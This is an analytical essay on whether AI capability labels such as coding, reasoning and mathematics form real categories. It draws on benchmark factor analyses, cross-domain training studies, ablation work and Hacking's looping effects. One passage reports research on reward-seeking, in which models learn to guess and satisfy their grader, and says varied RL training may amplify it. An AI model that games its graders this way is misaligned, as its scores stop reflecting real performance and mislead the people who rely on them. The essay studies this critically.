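Haznitrama and colleagues' single factor leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, and the categories might still show up there. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for patterns beyond a single factor in the scores of models released up to about late 2025. The first principal component explained about half the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on all the leading benchmarks. Only one other component was distinguishable from what random data would produce, and only barely.

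Models scored high on this other component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The author therefore named the component "Claudiness" and suggested it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on agentic coding.

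The strongest pattern in the scores after general capability, "Claudiness", only partly follows the usual labels. If those labels described the main differences between models, it should have separated, say, good coders from good mathematicians. It contrasts several kinds of agentic work, including playing the factory-building game Factorio, with a mixture of video, vision and mathematics, and it also separates models by developer. Epoch AI filled many gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models, so the scores may look more orderly than they are.

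### Groupings by difficulty

Some analysts do find several factors, but these don't match the labels well either. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, are both question-answering tasks, but they loaded most heavily on different factors. A mathematics test shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries, perhaps because both depend on exactness. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, loaded most heavily on a factor it shared with medical and legal questions.

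Maimon and colleagues found eight factors where others found one, partly because analysts can choose how to represent the factors. They can replace a set of factors with mixtures of the same factors, a step called rotation, without changing how well the set reproduces the correlations. Many choose a rotation in which each factor has high loadings on a few tasks and low loadings on the rest, because such factors are easier to name. This tends to break up a general factor. The eight factors are fairly robust. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared with little change. However, they do not present eight as the one correct number.

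Krakauer found another division that cuts across the labels. He analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and subtracted the first principal component to see which benchmarks still went together. GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, went with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, while MATH, also a mathematics benchmark, went with GPQA, which covers science. Krakauer interprets the pairs as "execution" and "reasoning".

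Krakauer also points out that seven of the ten correlations became negative once he had removed the first component, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation. Most of this effect is arithmetic. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, subtracting the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. This alone forces the correlations to average about −0.25. The two pairs are better evidence, because they also appeared when he removed the trend over time instead.

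Difficulty may explain the pairs better than "execution" and "reasoning" do. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier benchmarks, and MATH and GPQA are the harder ones. Two other analyses fit this explanation. Maimon and colleagues' first factor combines tasks as different as spotting paraphrases in the news and interpreting legal contracts, which they suggest belong together because they are relatively simple for models. Kearns studied 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and found three main factors. Scores on one began to rise in fairly small models, on the next in larger ones, and on the last mostly in the largest. The middle factor included both logical deduction and sarcasm detection.

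If difficulty explains these groupings, "problems about as hard as this one" could be a more projectible category than subject matter. But that category would not last, because a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be easy for all of them next year. Once nearly every model scores close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer rank them.

### Progress and shared ancestry

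Benchmark scores can be correlated across a sample of language models without reflecting a single ability, because newer models generally have more computing power behind them and are better at almost everything. Similarly, if a group of people aged three to thirty took tests of reading, arithmetic and ball-throwing, all the scores would be correlated because the older members would mostly do better on every test. That would not show that one ability lies behind reading and throwing. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete and covers models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark.

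Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model scored above or below that line. The mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns similarly adjusted for model size, measured by the number of weights in each network. Across 4,395 models, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

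Both adjustments are rough because two models of the same size, or from the same month, may differ greatly in how much data and computing power their developers used. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore come from general progress.

Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In his first analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. After he added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling the scores without adding size gave almost the same shares: 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, therefore seems to have split the factor. Size clearly matters, but Kearns's results do not show that the general factor is nothing more than size.

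Statistical methods usually assume that each case is independent of the others, but language models often share an ancestor. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. They include fine-tuned versions, merges that combine the weights of several models, and compressed versions that store the weights less precisely. Suppose one base model is good at both coding and logic puzzles, and two hundred people upload variants of it. The leaderboard would then seem to contain two hundred independent cases of the two skills occurring together, when the coincidence happened only once. Common ancestry raised a similar issue for Slater's fruit flies.

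Analysts have handled related models in several ways. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a set of 3,862, leaving 591. Desai and colleagues kept related models but treated each family as a unit when estimating the uncertainty of their correlations. Hardy and colleagues measured the effect of who submitted a model, a proxy for many differences in how people train and document their models. The submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

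None of these methods can make models independent when their developers have all learned from one another. Even when companies train models from scratch, they use much the same internet text and similar techniques. Kearns notes that companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, which makes it doubtful that published models are a fair sample of any larger group of models. This selection is another reason to doubt that correlations across today's models will hold for models built differently.

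### A worked example

A small calculation shows how general progress can hide a real category. Suppose that every benchmark score has the form

score = 0.85G + 0.3C + noise.

Here G is how advanced the model is in general, and C is a factor that benchmarks in the same category share. Each category has its own C. G, the Cs and the noise are independent of one another, and G, each C and each score have a variance of 1. The noise must therefore have a variance of 1 − 0.85² − 0.3² = 0.1875.

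Two benchmarks in the same category share both G and C, so their correlation is 0.7225 + 0.09, or about 0.81. Two benchmarks in different categories share only G, so their correlation is about 0.72. These invented figures are close to Epoch AI's medians of 0.79 and 0.68.

Among equally advanced models, G does not vary, so the variance of each score is 0.09 + 0.1875 = 0.2775, of which 0.09 is shared by benchmarks in the same category. Their correlation is therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.2775, or about 0.32. Benchmarks in different categories have a correlation of 0. The table also includes an intermediate case in which G has a quarter of its original variance, as might happen if all the models came from the same year.

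| Models compared | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of progress | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| A quarter of the variance in progress | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Equal progress | 0.32 | 0 |

The category has the same weight, 0.3, in all three rows, but its effect is much easier to see when the models are at a similar stage. A small gap like Epoch AI's therefore does not show that the categories are meaningless.

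The bottom row matters most to a company choosing between the best current models. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one score that another can predict. Across the full range of models, one coding score would predict about 66% of the variance in another, and a mathematics score would predict 52%. Among equally advanced models, the coding score would predict only about 11%, and the mathematics score none of it. Even if "coding" were a sound category, a single coding score would be a poor guide to which of two leading models would do better on the company's payroll software.

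When Krakauer and Kearns adjusted real benchmark scores for each model's date and size, the average correlations stayed well above zero. Either date and size are poor measures of progress, or models of the same age and size still differ in some general ability.

On the whole, the labels in use have passed the convergent check much more clearly than the discriminant one. Models that score well on one task tend to score well on nearly all of them, and most of what two reasoning benchmarks share they also share with tests of knowledge or mathematics. "Mathematics" seems too broad, since its easy and hard benchmarks can group with different benchmarks. "Coding" is harder to judge, because Desai and colleagues left out long programming tasks and only one of Krakauer's five benchmarks tested coding.

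### Why correlation cannot identify the mechanism

The calculation gives the same correlations whatever G and C are. G could be a single ability inside the network or the developer's budget, and C could be skill at coding or skill at whatever answer format the coding benchmarks use.

Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that one general intelligence lies behind people's scores on many tests. Krakauer explains that a general factor in the scores need not come from a general ability in the mind. On one rival theory, each test draws on many small processes, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. On another, abilities help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history. Boyd also allowed for clusters whose properties make one another more likely.

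Language models' scores on different benchmarks could correlate for a reason that has no close parallel in people. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are unrelated but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. "Claudiness" is a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, though the author does not consider it strong.

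The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. In the deep world, a model with high scores should also do well on an unfamiliar kind of problem, while in the contingent world it should do so only if its developer has prepared it for that kind. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on some unusual benchmark, absent from the training data, follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model. Researchers can learn more by training a model on one kind of task and measuring whether it improves at another.

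## What could hold a capability together

If training a model on mathematics also makes it better at programming, something must connect the two skills. They may rely on the same components of the network. The model may have learned strategies, such as checking its work, that help with both. Or its training may have covered so many kinds of task that it mostly reinforced habits useful for all of them. Any of these could be the homeostatic mechanism that Boyd's account usually requires. Researchers have looked for such mechanisms by training models on one subject and testing them on others, and by disabling parts of a network to see which skills get worse.

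### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a freely available model that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems and then tested them on other subjects. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and others by fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. The table gives some of the scores in per cent. The fine-tuned version shown is the one that imitated the larger model's "thinking" mode.

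| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

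Training the same network on the same mathematics problems improved its programming with one method and harmed it with the other. So the connection between the two skills depends on more than the subjects themselves. Fine-tuning may have strengthened something the two skills share while doing wider damage that hid the benefit, since the fine-tuned model also became much worse at following instructions.

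Huan and colleagues' transfer index is the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, multiplied by 100. With reinforcement learning, the index for reasoning tasks outside mathematics was 79.6, which suggests that most of the gain carried over. But the planning benchmark accounts for almost nine-tenths of that figure, because its low starting score made its relative gain so large. Without that benchmark, the index is about 15. Fine-tuning raised the planning score just as much, so the original network may mostly have failed to give answers in the required form.

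The gains also extended beyond "reasoning". Huan and colleagues class CoQA as a non-reasoning task, yet reinforcement learning on mathematics raised CoQA scores by 18 points, more than it raised scores in programming (11) or science (15). If one mechanism produced all these gains, "reasoning" is too narrow a name for the abilities it links.

Huan and colleagues compared the network's internal activity before and after training. Reinforcement learning shifted it less than fine-tuning did, and they give this as the reason other skills survived. The size of the shift cannot be the whole explanation, because on non-reasoning tasks the two versions in the table shifted by nearly the same amount (36.9 and 38.2 on the researchers' scale) but had average scores of 53.2% and 21.1%.

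### Training on six domains

A fuller test would train on each of several subjects separately. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using Guru, their collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers. Guru covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. The researchers drew 3,000 problems from each subject and used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 network on each set, and another copy on all 18,000 problems. Results were similar for networks of 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

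Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose much less unless the model had trained on the domain being tested. This is a problem for the idea that one mechanism lies behind everything called reasoning, because logic puzzles seem as good an example of reasoning as mathematics.

One of the puzzles is the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 0.6% and 1.0% on these puzzles. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all of Guru, which includes zebra puzzles, scored 39.4%.

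Writing a program and predicting what it will do (simulation) both look like coding skills, but practice at writing programs did little to improve simulation. The separation is incomplete, since one of the mathematics-trained models beat the Guru model on one of three simulation benchmarks, by 69.4% to 61.7%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science improved with training on other domains because the networks' pretraining data included a lot of all three. On this view, reinforcement learning on almost anything brings out skills that a network already has. They did not measure how much of each domain was in the pretraining data, but they tested whether the trained networks could solve problems that the original ones could not. On the AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter network caught up with the trained one when each had 64 attempts per problem, which suggests that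 it could already solve the same problems, but less reliably. On zebra puzzles, the trained networks solved problems that the original ones could not solve at all.

This explanation weakens the evidence for transfer. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier work in which random or even incorrect rewards improved models' mathematics, especially in the Qwen family. If a meaningless reward can raise a mathematics score, a rise after training on code does not show that the model learned any mathematics from the code. Huan and colleagues also used a Qwen model in their controlled experiment. To rule this explanation out, researchers would need to compare mathematics training with training that uses meaningless rewards, and repeat the experiment on models from other families.

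Difficulty mattered too, as it seemed to in the correlations between benchmark scores. Training on other domains readily improved scores on easier mathematics and programming benchmarks, but improved scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench much less. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained one model on a full range of mathematics problems and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval's short programming tasks (73.1% against 82.3%). The two models scored about the same on LiveCodeBench's harder programming problems. So even the connection between mathematics and programming varies with the difficulty of the problems in each.

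### Disabling parts of a network

If several skills depend on the same component, removing it should damage them all. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim et al., 2025) disabled parts of three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to investigate which abilities popular benchmarks depend on.

They began with ten abilities adapted from research on human intelligence, including deduction, temporal reasoning and recall of facts. For each ability they had another model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They then estimated how much each weight in the network contributed to answering those questions, by multiplying the weight by the rate at which the error changes with it. Finally they set the top 1.024% of these weights to zero, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and retested the model on ten benchmarks. The impact score is

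impact = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − score from guessing).

An impact of 1 would mean that the model had been reduced to guessing, and an impact of 0 that it had lost nothing.

LogiQA is a multiple-choice benchmark of logical reasoning. Disabling the weights for deduction had an impact of only 0.019 on LogiQA, less than disabling those for temporal or commonsense reasoning (0.033 each). On another logic benchmark, BIG-Bench Logical Deduction, disabling the deduction weights had an impact of 0.068, among the highest of the ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with similar labels can depend on different mixtures of abilities.

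The ranking of abilities on LogiQA is weak evidence because the differences are small. If the model scored 45% on this four-option test, 20 points above guessing, the gap between 0.019 and 0.033 would be about 0.3 of a percentage point. It is safer to conclude that removing the "deduction" weights hardly affected LogiQA. The benchmark may need little deduction, the method may have missed the relevant weights, or other weights may have served the same function. Ten volunteers matched sample questions to the intended abilities 92% of the time. This confirms that the questions look like tests of deduction, but it doesn't show that the network answers them by deducing.

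The impacts were largest on the programming benchmarks. On HumanEval they ranged from 0.047 for deduction to 0.328 for understanding relationships between things, and on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, all ten were between 0.092 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that coding draws on a broad range of abilities, which would mean that coding is held together mostly by abilities that aren't specific to it.

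However, programs may simply be easier to break. One wrong character can make a program fail, while a slightly damaged model can still answer a four-option multiple-choice question correctly. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights would help separate these explanations. If this hurt programming just as much, the large impacts would reflect fragility.

A shared component could also lie in the attention layers. When Kim and colleagues disabled the top weights for quantitative reasoning throughout the network, including those layers, accuracy on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K fell from 77% to about 10%. Accuracy also fell to about 10% when they instead disabled the top weights for recalling a passage, so the damage was too general to show which skills share components.

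Another line of evidence comes from how training changes a model. Reinforcement learning adjusts each layer's weights, which form a large table of numbers. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of this change can be ignored. The part that matters is close to a rank-1 change, in which every row of the table changes in the same proportions and only the strength differs from row to row. Keeping only this part preserved over 99% of the improvement in reasoning across eight models and seven training algorithms.

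We would expect such a simple change if training drew on something the network already had rather than building many separate skills. The change does not show whether mathematics and programming share the pattern. Researchers could check by taking the pattern from a model trained on mathematics, applying it to an untrained copy, and testing that copy on programming.

### Strategies that help one another

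Skills could also stay together without a common component if each made the others more useful. Boyd allowed for clusters like this, and the strategies people use to solve problems are good candidates. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines four of them in language models: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining.

Suppose a model is repairing a payroll program that underpays people. It might compare the program's output with a payslip worked out by hand (verification), drop its first theory about the fault when the theory doesn't fit (backtracking), and get the tax calculation right before moving on to pensions (a subgoal). It might also start from the correct payment and work out what each earlier step must have produced (backward chaining). These strategies plausibly support one another. Verification is little use to a model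 that never backtracks, and subgoals give the model something to verify.

Models that already showed these behaviours improved more through reinforcement learning. A small amount of fine-tuning to instil the behaviours enabled large gains in models that had lacked them, so the paper calls the behaviours a causal factor in self-improvement. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that the behaviours help a model learn, but it does not show that they strengthen one another, or that a model that learns to backtrack in mathematics will also do so in programming. According to the paper, which behaviours training amplifies probably depends heavily on the task, and coding, games and creative writing remain open questions.

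There are signs that verification and backtracking depend on the task. Both make answers longer, so if reinforcement learning strengthened them in every domain, answers should get longer in every domain. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on single domains, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and tables. Where answers got shorter, the models may have become more efficient, or may have learned something other than careful checking.

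A strategy can also spread to tasks where it does no good. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write an email telling a boss that the user was quitting. The fine-tuned model favoured many words typical of working through a problem, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", more than the original model did. They think this unnecessary deliberation lowers scores on tasks outside reasoning. A habit like this connects many tasks, but it makes a model better at some and worse at others, so it would not make good performance on one task go with good performance on the rest.

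### Rewarding whatever works across tasks

Training could hold skills together by favouring habits that pay off on many kinds of task. Evolutionary biologists describe a similar process with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success.

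*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track traits that spread during language model training even though the reward does not target them.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this might work for checking. Suppose a model checks its work in 20% of attempts, and that checked attempts succeed 60% of the time and unchecked ones 30%. Suppose also that training makes each type of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate. The average success rate is 0.36 and the covariance between checking and success is 0.048, so the share of checked attempts rises by 0.048 ÷ 0.36, or about 13 percentage points, to 33%, even though training doesn't reward checking directly.

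If the training now covers six kinds of task equally, and checking helps on all six, its share still rises to 33%. A trick that helps just as much on one kind of task but is useless on the other five rises from 20% to only about 23%. Varied training therefore gives general strategies an advantage over narrow ones. Real training changes a network's weights less directly than this, but the advantage should remain.

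In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a fuller mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and test it on a range of models and training set-ups. They want to use such measurements to test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

One strategy that could work on many kinds of task is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. *Physics of RL* studies a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo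 Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, but when vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect did not appear.

If reward-seeking did become common, it would raise scores on every task with a recognisable grader, so those scores would cluster and the cluster would have a real cause. But a company's payroll software has no grader, and a model that relied on guessing what a grader would reward might do badly there. As with Slater's thermostat, the mechanism would justify predictions only where it operates, in this case on tasks with a recognisable grader.

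Cheng and colleagues' mixed-training results fit the idea of general strategies. Models trained on all six domains did about as well on each as models trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. However, the mixed set contained as many problems from each domain as that domain's own set, so the models may have learned six separate skills that did not interfere with each other.

### General intelligence as a cluster

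The broadest proposal applies Boyd's account to intelligence as a whole. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that general intelligence in people, and perhaps in machines, is a homeostatic property cluster. It consists of abilities such as reasoning and memory, and mechanisms that keep them together under stress. He suggests ways to measure this and gives illustrative figures.

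Reynolds is responding to a test of general intelligence by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores a model in ten domains and gives each a weight of 10%. He objects that some abilities matter more than others. An ability might be central because others are built on it, because others collapse when it is degraded, or because strengthening it makes the whole system more stable. Experiments on AI systems could eventually measure the last two. Until then, he would set the weight of each domain by

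weight = λg + (1 − λ)s,

where g is how strongly the ability is tied to general intelligence in studies of people, s is a judgement about how far other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. Both g and s are scaled to add up to 1 across the domains.

Reynolds's example weights don't fully answer his own objection. He argues that equal weighting scores a model too highly if it can't store anything in long-term memory, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. But he gives long-term storage a weight of 7%, so a model without it loses fewer points than under equal weighting. He does weight processing speed even lower, at 6%. Applying g to language models is also risky, because abilities that go together in people may not do so in models.

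His other objection is that a single test cannot distinguish lasting abilities from fragile ones, so he proposes three indices of stability. The profile index measures whether a model keeps the same strengths and weaknesses when testers change the conditions, for example by rewording questions or taking away tools. Testers calculate the correlation r between the model's ten original scores and its ten new scores for each change. They then convert each r with the function arctanh, which makes correlations more suitable for averaging, take the mean, and convert back:

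profile index = (1 + tanh(mean of arctanh r)) ÷ 2.

For two changes with correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, the converted values are 1.472 and 0.693. Their mean, 1.083, converts back to 0.794, which gives an index of about 0.90. Reynolds suggests that 0.85 or more indicates a robust profile, so this model would pass even though one of the changes rearranged its strengths considerably. If the new scores had no relation to the old ones, the index would still be 0.5.

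The index also doesn't measure how good the model is. If a change in conditions halved every score, the correlation would be perfect and the index would be 1. Reynolds therefore asks testers to report the average score after the change as a fraction of the original average, which would be 0.5 in this case.

That addition reveals the loss, but the two figures together still do not detect homeostasis. A box of ten unrelated programs, among them a calculator, a dictionary and a chess engine, would have scores that kept the same shape and level through most changes in conditions, although no mechanism connects one program's performance with another's. The index is also undefined for a model that is equally good at everything, because a correlation requires both sets of scores to vary. Yet a closely connected cluster of abilities might well produce such an even profile.

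The durable learning index measures how much newly taught material a model retains one, three and seven days later, in fresh sessions without tools. A model whose weights do not change between sessions would score close to zero. Reynolds predicts that such models will also lose more of their ability to solve new reasoning problems after three days than models that retain what they learn. This seems unlikely, since a network whose weights have not changed should do equally well on the same questions three days later. The index measures a useful ability, learning on the job, but a low score does not mean that the model's existing skills are unstable.

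The error-decay index comes closest to homeostasis, because it measures whether a model recovers from mistakes. It multiplies the proportional fall in the error rate by one minus the share of all movement that was upward. Suppose a model's error rate over five attempts is 80%, 60%, 40%, 50% and 20%. The rate has fallen by three-quarters, and 10 of the 80 points of movement were upward, so the index is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66. This kind of self-correction could keep performance steady within a task, but it would hold mathematics and programming together only if the same process corrected errors in both.

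Reynolds combines the three indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a model that retains nothing scores close to zero overall, however dependable its other abilities are. The future experiments he suggests would test Boyd's idea better. Researchers would degrade one ability and measure what happens to the rest, then strengthen it and see whether the others become more stable. Kim and colleagues' method is an early version of the degrading step, and transfer experiments are close to the strengthening step.

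### How broad a category the evidence supports

The case for a shared mechanism is strongest for school and competition mathematics, short programming tasks and science questions, a group that crosses the usual capability labels. Reinforcement learning on one of these often improves the others, at least in Qwen models. The cause may be general strategies, which should help with unfamiliar problems, or skills left over from pretraining, which should help only with problems like those the network has already seen.

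"Coding" has weaker support as a separate category. The transfer experiments tested programs short enough to write in one go, and mathematics training could improve or harm performance on them, depending on the method. Predicting a program's output seems to need its own practice. Extending these results to long software-engineering jobs would be risky, because those jobs require a model to explore existing code, run commands and recover from failures over many steps. Verification and backtracking might matter more there than in any short test, but that needs separate experiments.

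The tasks called "reasoning" are too varied for any mechanism found so far to cover them all. Training on mathematics does little for logic puzzles and can improve conversation as much as it improves science. Narrower categories of task, such as zebra puzzles, fit a single mechanism better. "Reasoning" makes more sense as a category of process, because verification, backtracking and the other strategies are identifiable behaviours, and instilling them changes what a model can learn. Someone who wants to predict whether a model will cope with a new kind of problem may therefore learn more from watching how it works than from its average score on "reasoning" tasks.

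## Interactive kinds and looping effects

Shared components and strategies may explain why some of a model's skills go together, but developers choose the model's training tasks, and they can choose them by category. If they train a model on certain tasks because results are commonly reported under the heading "reasoning", the pattern that the category describes exists partly because of the category. Ian Hacking studied a similar process in people, which he called the looping effect. Experts sort people into kinds, the people change as a result, and the experts then have to revise what they believed about the kind.

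### Multiple personality

Hacking's standard example is multiple personality, a psychiatric diagnosis for people who seem to have several distinct personalities that take turns in control. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) dates its revival to about 1970, when a few sensational cases resembled ones that doctors had discussed a century earlier and largely forgotten. Patients had two or three personalities at first, but within a decade the average was 17.

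Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, divides the process into five stages, which fit the details in Hacking's lecture as follows.

1. Psychiatrists introduce the concept of multiple personality and a label for it.
2. They classify some people under the label and treat them accordingly. Treatment came to include drawing out more and more "alters", the patient's additional personalities.
3. Some of these people come to identify with the kind, whether consciously or not. Psychiatrists held that sexual abuse in childhood caused the condition, and patients who knew this recovered memories of abuse.
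4. These people grow more different from everyone else and acquire new properties. The number of alters rose, and some patients began to meet in "split bars". Hacking had written in 1986 that there could never be such places, and he visited one in 1991.
5. Psychiatrists revise the concept, or their beliefs about it, to match. A large number of personalities became one of the standard symptoms.

The first four stages are classificatory feedback, in which classifying people changes them. In the fifth, the change in the patients leads psychiatrists to change the classification, which completes the looping effect. The process can then repeat. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to arrive with wholly separate personalities, and patients stopped arriving with them.

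The numbers alone do not prove that the patients changed, because how many alters psychiatrists find depends on how hard they look. Hacking notes that believers in the diagnosis think there were undetected cases in 1955, while sceptics think there were no real cases even in 1985. He therefore rests his argument on a more modest claim that he thinks both sides can accept: in 1955 nobody lived as a "multiple", in the sense of thinking of themselves that way and dealing with family and employers on that basis, and by 1985 people did.

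Khalidi infers that if psychiatrists had introduced a different concept, some of the same unhappy people might have developed different symptoms. Their suffering was real, but its form depended partly on the classification.

Hacking thought that looping effects required more than a name. His framework has five elements: the classification, the people classified, institutions, knowledge about the kind, and the experts who produce that knowledge. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics, annual conferences, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows. Capability categories have a counterpart for each element. "Coding" is a classification, and its members are models or tasks. Companies and testing firms are the institutions, published scores make up much of the knowledge, and benchmark designers are among the experts.

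### Growing into a category or out of it

Khalidi calls a kind like multiple personality self-fulfilling, since people changed in ways that made them fit it better. A kind is self-defeating when classifying people leads them to stop fitting it. His example is the category of child abuser, because some people placed in it reject the label and change their behaviour until it no longer applies to them. "Tasks that AI cannot do" would be a self-defeating category if developers used it as a list of things to train on.

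When people leave a category, its membership changes, but nobody has to understand the category differently. Khalidi considers this a relatively minor outcome. The effect could be larger if other people got involved. Campaigners might persuade the public that child prostitution is a form of child abuse, which would change how people understand abuse. In that case, the people reacting to the classification are not the ones it classifies. With capability categories, at least in the simplest case, the reaction would also have to come from people outside the category, because developers read benchmark results and change the models.

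### Interactive and indifferent kinds

Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, uses the term "interactive kinds" for classifications that affect their members in this way, such as "hyperactive child". He contrasts them with indifferent kinds, such as "quark". Calling something a quark does not affect it. An indifferent kind can still be dangerous or man-made. Plutonium can kill people, and people made almost all of it, but it does not respond to its classification.

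The word "interactive" describes the classification, not the individual child. Schools once put children they considered hyperactive in classrooms designed to minimize stimulation, with bare walls, curtained windows, desks far apart and a teacher in a plain black dress. The classification affected even children who had never heard the word "hyperactive", because the school had acted on it.

By 2006 Hacking had rejected a distinct class of interactive kinds, though he still believed in looping effects. He had modelled interactive kinds, which he first called "human kinds", on the philosophers' notion of natural kinds, and he had come to think that no clear class of natural kinds existed either. In *Kinds of People* (2007), the published version of the lecture of the same title, Hacking uses this to answer the philosopher Rachel Cooper, who had argued that human kinds are not fundamentally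 distinct from natural ones. He replies that nobody can define the two classes clearly enough for them to be either distinct or not.

Khalidi kept the term but defined an interactive kind as one that people create or significantly change by forming a concept of it and acting on that concept. This definition does not depend on separating people from everything else, and a kind can meet it without looping. Scientists conceived of the element roentgenium and then made it by fusing bismuth and nickel in an accelerator, so it depends on their concept. But the atoms do not keep changing in ways that would force chemists to revise that concept. A capability category could be like roentgenium if developers formed the idea of a skill, trained models to have it and never needed to revise the idea.

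### Does feedback make a category unstable?

Hacking argued in 1999 that, because of looping, the targets of the social sciences "are on the move", while those of the natural sciences are stationary. If he is right, projecting findings from some members of a human category to others is risky, because the members may have changed by the time researchers learn about them.

Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, reconstructs the argument in four steps:

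1. People are aware of how others classify them and change in response.
2. Classifications in the human sciences therefore change the experience and behaviour of the people classified (classificatory feedback).
3. Experts must revise the classifications to accommodate these changes (looping effects).
4. So the things that the human sciences classify are inherently unstable.

Tsou accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows from them. People who learn that they have HIV may feel stressed or stigmatised, and may change how they live. None of this gives doctors a reason to change what "HIV" means or how they diagnose it. Their predictions about treatment also remain good, because patients with the diagnosis still share the relevant biology. Doctors might revise the classification after a scientific discovery, but that would not be a looping effect, because a change in the patients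 would not have prompted it.

HIV is an easy case for Tsou because a diagnosis cannot change what makes a virus HIV. Depression is harder because patients' feelings and behavior are part of what doctors diagnose. Tsou argues that the general category is still stable. The largest cross-cultural study of depression found a common core of signs around the world, including sadness, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness. A patient who comes to think of herself as depressed may act differently, but doctors can still use persistent sadness as a criterion.

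Patients with depression more typically report headaches and dizziness in China, and guilt in Western societies. Tsou suggests that looping effects can create subtypes like these while the broad category stays the same. The variation is only weak evidence of looping, because cultures differ in many ways besides how their doctors classify people. But the example shows that a category can be stable at one level of detail and unstable at another. Similarly, "coding" might keep its meaning for years while narrower categories within it appear and fall out of use.

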